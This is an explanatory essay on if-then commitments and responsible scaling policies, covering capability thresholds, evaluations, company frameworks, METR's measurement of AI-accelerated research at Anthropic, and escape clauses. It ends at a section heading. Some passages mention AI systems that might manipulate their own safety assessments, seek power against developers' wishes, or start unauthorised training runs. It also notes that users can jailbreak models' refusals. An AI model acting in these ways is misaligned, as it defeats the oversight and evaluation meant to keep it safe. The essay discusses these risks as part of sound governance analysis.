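# If-then commitments for dangerous AI capabilities: the case made by Holden Karnofsky and METR

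## What is an if-then commitment, and why did Karnofsky and METR propose it?

An if-then commitment is an AI developer's promise to have specific protections in place if one of its models has a specific dangerous capability. If the protections are missing, the developer promises to delay releasing the model, or building stronger ones, until they are in place. For example, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must ensure that users can't easily get that help from it. The level of ability at which the promise applies is called the capability threshold. The protections are mostly barriers to misuse and security for the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards. Developers run tests called evaluations to check whether a model has the dangerous capability or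 is close to it.

Companies publish these promises in documents with names like "responsible scaling policy" or "frontier safety framework". Twelve companies had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It did much to develop and promote the idea, together with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded and led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Both presented it as a first step that companies could take on their own while governments worked out rules.

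### Where the idea came from

METR set out the scheme in September 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals; it changed its name that December. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with much of the content and design, and thanks Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had published a policy a week earlier. Anthropic (2023) described its commitments as in the spirit of the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice". The general theory and the first company policy were developed alongside each other, so neither is independent support for the other. OpenAI followed in December 2023, and Google DeepMind had a framework by May 2024.

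Karnofsky credits the term "if-then commitments" to *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), which *Science* published in May 2024. They asked the major AI companies to state which safety measures they would take if specific "red-line" capabilities appeared in their systems. But they saw these promises as a stopgap until regulation was complete, and their main proposal was law that tightens automatically when AI reaches certain milestones.

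Governments took up the idea at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, agreed to publish frameworks defining which risks they would treat as intolerable. In the extreme case, they promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). In the same release, Bengio welcomed the agreement and said regulation would have to accompany it.

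Karnofsky's fullest statement of the case is a primer he wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, in September 2024. He had a stake in the subject. He had helped METR define responsible scaling policies and had since been privately encouraging companies to adopt them. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is co-founder and president of Anthropic, whose policy he presented as one of three working examples. He joined Anthropic in January 2025, as Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune*. He works there on the design of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to his profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, *Holden Karnofsky*. These ties don't determine whether his arguments are sound, but where he supports a point with a company's account of its own conduct, the point needs other evidence.

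### The weapons-advice example

The primer centers on one example, in which the danger is that a model spreads expertise. According to congressional testimony that Karnofsky cites, about 30,000 people could assemble any influenza virus whose genome is public (he adds that others might put the number lower). Hardly any of them want to hurt anyone. A model that could stand in for such an expert, answering questions and looking at photographs of the work in progress, would make expert advice available to every would-be attacker with an internet connection.

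Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but in 2024 users could get around these refusals with certain patterns of dialogue, which is known as jailbreaking. Nobody knew when, or whether, a reliable fix would come. Even a perfect fix would not stop someone who stole the model's weights, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

Karnofsky put the threshold at the ability to advise a malicious actor interactively, well enough to give that actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In the notes to the Carnegie Endowment primer, he described the actor as having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise or experience in the field, and he defined a "substantial chance" as, for instance, more than 10 percent. He left open how much damage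 counts as catastrophic, but gave the Covid-19 pandemic, with its 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as one point of reference.

A developer may deploy a model over that line only in ways that would reliably prevent a determined actor from getting the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can. The ban covers storage because even a model that no customer has used is dangerous if someone can steal the weights. Karnofsky added that, in practice, a developer would probably have to pause further development once warning signs appeared.

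Karnofsky suggested using a red team to check whether the protections for deployment were good enough. These testers, perhaps from outside the company, would try to extract the dangerous help and approve the safeguards only if they could not. Security is harder to certify because a single weakness can defeat the other protections, and he pointed to guidelines from the research organisation RAND on what it takes to keep out different kinds of attackers.

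Karnofsky assumed "provisionally" that some version of this commitment would be worthwhile, but he did not try to show that this particular one is. He said that depends on which weapons count and how much risk they pose. The example therefore explains how a commitment works without settling where the threshold should be. In a December 2024 follow-up for the Carnegie Endowment, he sketched methods for choosing thresholds and hoped that they would one day rest on extensive public analysis of threats, protections and costs.

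### Testing for the capability

The most direct evaluation would give talented, determined people with no relevant training basic equipment and the AI model, and tell them to make and release the weapon. Their success rate would be compared with that of a control group that has search engines and textbooks but no model. Nobody can run this experiment, so Karnofsky described several substitutes, each easier to run but less direct than the last.

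The test closest to the ideal is a laboratory study in which participants attempt the hardest steps on a harmless proxy, such as a pathogen that does not spread between humans. It is expensive and takes months. Another option uses no AI. A human expert plays the part of a future model over Slack for one group of novices, while a second group works without help. This shows which steps beginners fail and where advice helps, though it does not test any existing model. Researchers can turn the transcripts into quick automated tests. The study could also show that the feared risk is not real. Question sets in biology and chemistry, the most common kind of test when Karnofsky wrote, are the furthest from the ideal.

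Cheap tests, such as sets of exam questions, are better at ruling out a dangerous capability than at confirming one. Answering exam questions is much easier than coaching an amateur through months of laboratory work, so a model that fails the questions is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, but passing doesn't show that a model would be a good one. The questions are therefore useful only until models do well on them, when the developer has to move to slow and expensive studies. Anthropic planned for this in 2023 by having a high score on a simple test trigger a more thorough one.

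Even the reassuring result can mislead. A model that fails today may succeed with better prompting, some extra training or access to tools. Bengio and colleagues put the limitation flatly: evaluations can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but "cannot reliably rule them out", and decisions that depend on a model's staying below a line therefore need large safety margins. (The opposite error happens too, when a model has memorised answers to similar problems and looks more able than it is.)

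Anthropic's 2023 policy sets a numerical safety margin. The company promised to test for the next level of danger every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power that a model of that ability would have needed if training methods had not improved. It designed the tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold buffer. If a model becomes dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, for example, the tests should trigger at 10. In the worst case, a model falls just short of that level at one test and has grown to nearly 40 units by the next. The tests then trigger with the model still a third below the danger point, which leaves some room for training to continue while the evaluators finish their work.

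The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that someone knows how ability grows with compute and how much compute makes a model dangerous. Anthropic conceded in the same document that no one could truly put an upper bound on what a model can do. A buffer gives much less protection against a test that measures the wrong thing than against testing too rarely.

METR wanted a good policy to have five components. Three are the thresholds, protections and tests, which it called limits, protections and evaluation. The fourth, response, is whether the developer is prepared to pause if it cannot improve its protections quickly, and to handle a dangerous model cautiously enough in the meantime. The fifth, accountability, covers how outsiders can verify that the company is following the policy, how they can criticise it, and what stops the company from changing it hastily or secretly. Besides weapons,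 METR applied the scheme to models that could copy themselves and gather resources on their own, and to models that could automate AI research, for which it thought sufficient protections might take a long time to invent.

### The case for the scheme, and the objections

Much of the appeal of if-then commitments was political, because people who expect dangerous models soon and people who never expect them can accept the same commitment. The first group expects it to produce real protections, while the second expects little beyond some testing. METR pitched its policies to both groups, adding the condition "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" in brackets.

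That condition is the weakest part of the compromise. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky conceded that it will probably never be possible to fully rule out a dangerous capability in a model, and that the framework is unlikely to be cautious enough for people who think the risks are huge and imminent. He also conceded to the other camp that it is hard to know whether a specific risk outweighs the benefits lost to a restriction. Some of METR's readers worried that its page would make a conditional pause look like a good substitute for an immediate pause or for regulation, and METR edited the text in October 2023 to reject that interpretation.

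The two camps can agree on the form of the rule and still disagree about where to set the threshold and what to do when a test is inconclusive. If protections start only when a test comes back positive, work can continue after an unclear result. Bengio and colleagues instead wanted developers to carry the burden of showing that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits.

Another argument is that if-then commitments help companies plan. A company that expects a capability in a certain number of years, and has promised not to release it unprotected, knows what it must build and by when. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), speaking as METR's policy director, likewise described the policies as a roadmap for keeping safety and security in step with AI progress. As evidence, Karnofsky cited Anthropic's statement that its security, red-teaming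 and other teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to be ready for the next level. This is the company's own account, but it is at least the kind of effect we would expect if the argument is right.

If-then commitments are only as useful as the forecasts of risk behind them. Karnofsky allowed that today's commitments might come to look "ill-conceived or irrelevant", and that risks nobody has thought of might turn out to matter more. He replied that many different threats call for the same protections, above all security for the model weights, so the effort would seldom be wasted. This argument is persuasive for security but less so for safeguards against one particular misuse. He also excluded harms that build up over many small incidents, since these may be better handled by noticing them and reacting. Anthropic defined only the next level of danger and promised to define the one after that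 before training models that reached it, a method it likened to building an aeroplane while flying it.

Karnofsky also hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to build strong protections because they can't sell powerful models without them. But this works only on companies bound by the rule, and a company that ignores the rule can ship sooner. Karnofsky wrote that voluntary commitments should not be expected to stop companies "racing toward large commercial opportunities", and that as capabilities get cheaper, more developers will reach them and will be less likely to all follow the same practices. METR also warned that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones rush ahead. Both proposed an escape clause that lets a developer proceed if less careful rivals are moving ahead. Karnofsky also argued that a rule forcing better security partly offsets the disadvantage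 it creates for cautious developers, because reckless rivals can steal models from a developer with poor security.

The case for if-then commitments depends heavily on the claim that voluntary policies prepare the way for law. Companies can write, test and revise a policy faster than a legislature can, and regulators would inherit practices that had held up in use, along with people who knew how to run them. Karnofsky sketched a timetable in which voluntary commitments spread for a year or two, industry standards and outside audits follow, and regulation becomes possible "as soon as two or so years from now". He wrote that in the long run regulators should hold developers to stricter rules than the developers would choose for themselves.

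One objection is that the science is too new for companies to have anything to practice. METR was unsure whether anyone could build tests that catch early signs of danger without constant false alarms. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, answered that AI companies should develop risk management the way they develop products, releasing early and improving with use, because waiting for mature methods would be too slow. That is a reasonable case for starting, but it doesn't ensure that the methods will mature before dangerous models arrive. The primer acknowledges that if progress is fast, nobody should assume the commitments will be adequate.

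The argument that voluntary if-then commitments would serve as a rehearsal for regulation has held up fairly well, at least in that law has borrowed the format. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework that covers how they define and assess their thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has signatories define tiers of risk by what models can do. In both cases, however, companies still set the thresholds themselves, which falls short of the stricter outside standard that Karnofsky had in mind.

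### *Common Elements* and the spread of the policies

METR has tracked adoption in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), which was first published in August 2024 and compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR updated it in November 2024 and again in March 2025 (METR, 2025), and the December 2025 edition covers twelve companies. METR identifies nine elements, quotes the passages in which each company addresses them, and records which policies contain each element.

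| Element | Policies containing it, of twelve |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Protections at deployment | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Drawing out a model's full capabilities in tests | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| Updating the policy | 12 |

Three of the twelve policies (Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's) have no capability thresholds by this count, so they lack the "if" of an if-then commitment and are better described as general safety policies. The least common element is a promise to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing. Without this, a negative test result is only weak evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability. Policies that share an element can also differ substantially. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely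 heavily on numerical benchmark scores, unlike most of the others, and that Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise risks in particular domains over catastrophic ones.

The count is good evidence of adoption. Ten of the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul are on the list, and METR mentions similar documents from IBM and Samsung. It cites nothing from the other four: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

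METR's December 2025 comparison covers only the text of companies' policies, so it is not evidence that companies comply with them. A company gets credit for accountability by stating that it intends to set up oversight, whether or not any audit takes place, and a company that ignored its policy would score the same as one that followed it. Anthropic's policy was at version 2.2 when METR made the comparison. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, after a rewrite that dropped the company's promise to pause on its own. METR, which also advises companies on writing these policies, labels the comparison descriptive and states that it does not represent METR's recommendations.

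## Why is automated AI research a trigger, and how would anyone know it had been reached?

Automated AI research means AI doing the work of AI researchers and engineers, or greatly speeding up AI progress. A model that writes better training code harms nobody directly, yet six of the nine company policies with capability thresholds have one for this ability. The worry is that it could bring on the other dangers quickly, before anyone has prepared for them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, made this argument and proposed five criteria for choosing any threshold:

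- There is a plausible account of how a model with the ability, widely deployed without special protections, would add to the risks society already faces.
- The protections are hard to build. If they are quick and cheap, developers can adopt them straight away and don't need an if-then commitment.
- The potential damage is very high. Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing over $10 billion, allowing for how society would react.
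- The description is definite enough to guide the design of a limit evaluation.
- The ability might emerge fairly soon.

A limit evaluation is the hardest test of an ability that a developer could in principle run within a year or so and use to make decisions. For weapons advice, the test might be whether a model can coach an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passes might still be harmless in the real world, but the developer would have no practical way left to check. Karnofsky argued that the developer should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it. Limit evaluations also help people design easier tests, each of which can check for one thing that the full test requires.

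Karnofsky's threshold for AI research can be met in either of two ways. The first is AI that can do all the tasks of the main capability research teams at a top AI company, or the equivalent, for a similar total cost. The second is AI that, by any mechanism, dramatically accelerates progress compared with 2022–2024, a period of fast progress with good data. The second test is included because AI may not resemble a human researcher and could be poor at parts of the job while still speeding up the rest enormously.

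### The feedback loop

Karnofsky estimated that each of the top AI teams had no more than a few hundred researchers and engineers. Once a model can do the job of one of them, the company can run many copies of it at once on the chips that trained it. He thought this could amount to adding hundreds of thousands of researchers, or more. The copies would build better models, which would in turn be better at AI research.

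Extra researchers don't speed up progress in proportion, because they need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows a simple formula for this from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

With computing power fixed, a thousandfold increase in labour multiplies the pace by about 45. The exponents are assumptions, and nobody has data from near that range, but even a much smaller multiple would be a drastic change. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* examines two limits: fixed computing power and the months it can take to train each new model. It predicts that both will slow the loop but not necessarily stop it, since better algorithms also make experiments and training runs more efficient.

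Karnofsky saw three dangers in such an acceleration. AI could become vastly better than people at weapons development, hacking, persuasion and military technology in quick succession, leaving little time to prepare. Training methods would also change fast, which could raise the risk of models developing dangerous goals of their own. A company or country a few months ahead could end up with far more capable AI than everyone else, which would upset the balance of power and reward whoever took the least care.

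Karnofsky called the risks from misaligned AI and from power imbalances "speculative and highly debatable". He offered no damage figure for them, whereas for biological weapons he could point to the trillions of dollars lost in the Covid-19 pandemic. The threshold meets his damage criterion only if one accepts the argument about the loop.

Karnofsky's other reason for the threshold is that AI will probably master AI research before robotics, surveillance technology or other fields that might need thresholds of their own. AI companies have a strong incentive to train their models for AI research, where experiments are fast and little of the work is physical. A model that can run a long research project has also shown that it can plan, coordinate and deal with surprises. This makes the ability worth testing for even if progress never accelerates.

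### The protections it would need

Karnofsky wanted protections against a wide range of risks in advance, because so many could arrive together. Model weights would ideally be secure against strong state espionage programmes, since a thief could go from far behind to competitive in one step. Developers would need a plan to prevent and detect AI that seeks power against their wishes, ideally one backed by a wide consensus of alignment researchers. He also thought regulatory oversight and international coordination could be important, because a race for a self-reinforcing lead might end in violent conflict.

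A company can spend more on security, but it can't promise a scientific consensus or an international agreement. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists more modest measures that are largely within a developer's control. They include tools for catching internal AI agents that misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs. Developers would also tell their governments promptly about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research.

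Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) goes further than Karnofsky on insiders. It recommends that developers at this threshold show that even employees with the highest access, including the chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. It also recommends very high standards of evidence, because by this stage AI systems may be doing much of the research behind the safety assessment and may be capable of manipulating it. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to meet them alone.

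### Where companies draw the line

The definitions METR collected in December 2025 differ a good deal. To compare them, suppose AI doubles the pace of a company's progress for a year, but the company still needs its human researchers.

| Company and level | Definition in December 2025 | Does a doubled pace cross it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 | Fully automates the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher | Not by itself |
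| Anthropic, AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerates the rate of effective scaling | Depends on "dramatically" |
| OpenAI, High | Equals giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Very probably |
| OpenAI, Critical | Superhuman research agent, or a model generation in one fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months | No |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Has been used to accelerate progress substantially over historical rates | Probably |
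| Google DeepMind, automation | Fully automates any Google team working on AI capabilities, at comparable cost | No |
| Magic | Dramatically accelerates effective compute scaling, or can replace high-level researchers | Depends on "dramatically" |
| Microsoft, High | Does several days' worth of general work alone, or most coding at expert level | Not by itself |
| Microsoft, Critical | Fully automates AI research at a fraction of the labour cost | No |
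| Amazon | Replaces human researchers and fully automates work on frontier models that pose severe risk | No |

Meta has no separate threshold for automated AI research. It treats such research as a capability that could strengthen a model's other abilities, and considers it when testing for those.

A definition that requires AI to replace researchers doesn't cover the model in this example, however much it speeds up the people it works with. OpenAI's Critical level includes a test of pace, but the threshold is very high. OpenAI illustrates it with an improvement like the one from its o1 model to o3 taking only four weeks, which implies that the same improvement would take about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. Doubling that pace would cut the time to about ten weeks, which is still too slow to meet the test.

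*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, argues that this test would be met only after seven months at five times the old pace, when about three years' worth of progress had already accumulated. It also objects that OpenAI has not defined a "generational improvement" or said how long "several months" is. The objection about timing is fair for the test of pace, which OpenAI itself calls a lagging indicator. The other criterion for Critical, a superhuman research agent, could be met earlier, but it would work as a trigger only if someone could recognise such an agent.

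Anthropic had replaced both of its levels by April 2026. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model would cross the threshold if it could substitute for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold would also be met if the rate of progress doubled and AI had plausibly done much to cause the increase. The policy no longer has a separate level for entry-level research, although it allows that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

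Doubling the pace of progress is harder than doubling researchers' output, and Anthropic reworded the policy that April to clarify this. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only triples, methods must become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of software progress. By Greenblatt's formula, that would take about seven times the research labour if research computing power stayed fixed.

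Between April and July 2026, Anthropic made the test stricter. Version 3.4 requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate expected without significant AI help and the fastest extended rate seen without it, measured over at least three model generations. It also requires that the trend "seems likely" to lead to still greater acceleration, instead of the April text's "could". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the updated threshold among the changes to the policy. OpenAI's definitions appear to have been more stable, since in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework, which contains them, as the foundation of its approach.

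### Testing the work and watching the pace

Karnofsky offered two broad strategies for measuring this ability but did not settle on one limit evaluation. The first strategy is to give a model tasks taken from the jobs of AI researchers and engineers, as public test sets such as MLE-bench and RE-Bench do. This can reveal the ability before anyone has used it to speed up a company's work. But practical tests are shorter and tidier than the job. Research changes direction as results come in, and some of its most important tasks take months and a large computing budget to judge.

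They may also stop being informative well before a model can do the job. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, but admitted that ruling out this ability was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Companies can also ask their staff how much AI helps. A forum comment in *wunan's Shortform* cites an Anthropic system card, the safety document published with a model, in which heavy users reported a median twofold speed-up. Another commenter doubted the figure because an earlier METR study found that people overestimate how much AI speeds up their own work.

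METR had similar doubts when it reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes a case that rested heavily on non-public evidence, including internal test suites, monitoring for acceleration and a staff survey. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also found that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it, which a company would miss if it tested only for full automation.

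Karnofsky's other strategy is to track how fast models improve and look for acceleration. This covers every way AI might help, including ways that no set of tasks anticipates. But it detects acceleration only once it is under way, needs a trustworthy baseline, and can't by itself distinguish AI's contribution from that of more staff or chips.

The two methods work better together. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes a danger line of software progress at three times the normal pace, with two early warnings. One is an observed doubling of the pace. The other is AI that can do so many research tasks by itself that a tripling might be close. The second warning is there in case the pace goes from double to triple too quickly for the first to help.

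### METR's measurement at Anthropic

The most detailed outside measurement of the pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August to October, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

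METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was "around twice" the earlier rate, and it would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

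When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later acceleration look greater than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the evidence comes largely from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work.

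Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and to disclose where they depended on redacted material.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, though it thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Tadepalli disputes the 80 percent figure because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. He calculates that counting this extra power brings AI's share below half. Ruling out growth in training compute doesn't answer his objection, which is about compute for experiments. But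 Anthropic's threshold requires only that automation is plausibly a substantial cause, so a share somewhat below half could still qualify.

### Have current models crossed the threshold?

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version that METR read was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall speedup had passed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. Describing that as "not yet" two is accurate but gives readers little idea of how close it was.

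On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk from automated research as low. It judged the model to be well below the company's human researchers and engineers, and its effect on the pace of research to be in line with current trends. METR's outside testing was consistent with that assessment.

By November, the disagreement was more about whether the threshold had been crossed than about immediate danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026),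 in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes that statement and argues that Anthropic has already met the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Anthropic nevertheless decided that its next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not reach the threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected, citing METR's figure of 1.9, though in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) he accepted the company's judgements on biological weapons and, tentatively, on misalignment.

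The figure of 1.9 can't establish whether the threshold has been reached, because its confidence interval extends well above and below two. The baseline is also uncertain. Anthropic's test compares the current pace with progress made without significant AI help, while METR's comparison period runs to October 2025. If AI was already helping by then, the true ratio is higher. But the estimate of 1.4 from all developers' models is a real reason to doubt that the threshold has been reached. The policy's wording favours Cotra's reading, because the threshold counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. A company that says it may imminently meet such a test is therefore close to saying that it has. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

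METR's assessment doesn't show where OpenAI or Google DeepMind stand. If the same pace were measured at OpenAI, it would very probably exceed the company's High level but fall far short of the fivefold speed-up in its Critical level. There was also less outside evidence on OpenAI's models. Self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no external evaluator, according to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*.

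## Does crossing a threshold mean a pause?

Crossing a threshold does not by itself oblige a developer to stop. Under the formula in Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer, a developer delays "deployment and/or development" only "if needed" to get protections ready. A company that builds its protections early can train and sell a model above the threshold without any delay, while a company that is late has to pause until its protections are ready.

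The words "and/or" leave open which activity stops. In METR's 2023 example about biological weapons, this depends on which protection is missing. A developer that can't prevent users from getting help with a weapon should not deploy the model, even to its own staff. A developer with weak security should protect the weights as well as it can and stop building models that could give such help until its security improves. For models that can copy themselves and gather resources, METR suggested confining them to extremely secure settings, pausing development, or both.

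The first company policies, which Karnofsky quotes, also varied. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. OpenAI barred further development only of models that still posed a "critical" risk after protections. Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that it would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early warning tests. It could therefore avoid a pause if the extra measures gave it enough assurance.

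### Automated AI research and the indefinite pause

METR went further for AI that could cause human extinction, or that could automate AI research and so hasten that danger. It wrote that a policy "might commit to an indefinite pause" until protections had improved enough, because the necessary scientific advances might take an unpredictable amount of time. METR was suggesting what companies could promise, and "indefinite" meant that the end date was unknown, not that the pause would be permanent.

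Automated AI research is the hard case for a conditional delay. A company that pauses over weapons advice controls most of what it needs to resume. It can't set its own restart date for automated research, because the expert consensus and international coordination that Karnofsky wanted depend on other people, including competitors. Even the scientific requirements may be out of reach for years. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic acknowledged that its higher safety levels might require breakthroughs to produce affirmative evidence that a model was safe, which was "generally not possible today".

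In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Karnofsky wrote that even decades might not be enough time to prepare. He found it plausible that the world should spend decades either paused or alternating between small increases in scale and further pauses.

A developer that paused at this threshold would also lose an unusual amount of ground to any rival that carried on, because the rival's models would help to build their successors. Developers would therefore be most tempted to get around their commitments at the threshold where a pause might have to last longest.

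### The escape clause

Karnofsky and METR both allowed for exceptions to the commitments. Karnofsky's sample wording in the Carnegie Endowment primer lets a company "cease adhering to these commitments" if a developer that doesn't follow them is close to building more capable models. It places no duties on a company that does this, although he referred readers to METR for more detailed language.

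Under METR's version, a developer may continue only if it believes that the risks from other developers' scaling are unacceptably high and it has exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It must then:

- keep working with governments on immediate limits that would apply to every developer, itself included;
- tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it is invoking the clause and that its scaling is no longer safe;
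- make clear that AI systems, including its own, pose an immediate risk of catastrophe;
- be accountable for the decision to proceed.

METR's sample text for companies calls this "a dire situation" and adds that the developer would seek the US government's views. It sets much stricter requirements for a company's behavior than Karnofsky's clause does, but its trigger is arguably looser. Karnofsky's clause applies when a rival is close to taking the lead, while METR's text applies when others are moving forward with "comparably dangerous" models, so a company that is still ahead could use it.

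A commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), a post by the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, complained that companies could break their commitments if they feared losing the race to a less careful competitor. In the commenter's view, the policies therefore could not prevent a race unless governments intervened, though Anthropic was still right to include such a clause. The complaint is largely correct. Pausing is harder for a company when its rivals are close, and the clause applies then, so it removes the constraint just when it starts to matter.

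In 2024 Karnofsky hoped this situation was not imminent, because the few developers likely to build the next generation of leading models had shown interest in if-then commitments. But a developer that has made no such commitments can trigger the clause once it gets close enough. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework.

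Defenders of the clause can reply that stopping alone may not make anyone safer. If one careful company stops while its careless rivals continue, the rivals will still build the dangerous model, perhaps a little later and with weaker protections. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky worried about an "honor system" in which those most concerned about the risks drop out of AI development and the least concerned race ahead. Christiano (2023) made a similar point about countries in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. If only the West paused large training runs while factories kept making computing hardware, work could move to laxer jurisdictions, and progress could be faster once the pause ended. He called the overall effect on risk "ambiguous".

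The strength of this reply depends on the size of the company's lead. A company that is a year ahead could stop for several months without losing its lead, and could use the time to develop protections that others might copy, but a company level with three rivals would fall behind. Another problem with the reply is that every developer can use it at once, each pointing to the others.

Something similar was already in company policies by 2025. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, reasoning that it would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Google DeepMind's third framework, unlike its second, let the company justify deployment by comparing the risk it added with the risk its competitors added. When companies measure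 themselves against each other, one company lowering its standards gives others a reason to lower theirs.

METR's duties might slow that slide, because a company that must tell the authorities that its own work is unsafe has a reason to hesitate, and the authorities have a reason to intervene. But the company itself decides whether it has exhausted the alternatives, and outsiders may be unable to check its claims about a rival's progress. The clause lets a company keep its promise by admitting the danger instead of stopping, and the admission reduces risk only if someone acts on it.

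Developers could get around the problem by stopping together. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines how they could do this when one of them discovers a sufficiently dangerous model. Another commenter on Hubinger's post wanted each company to publish one policy for what it would do alone and stricter ones for what it would do under an agreement. Readers could then see how much caution a company was giving up because of competition. Anthropic's 2026 policy similarly separates its own promises from its recommendations for the industry.

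### Conditional or immediate: the argument of October 2023

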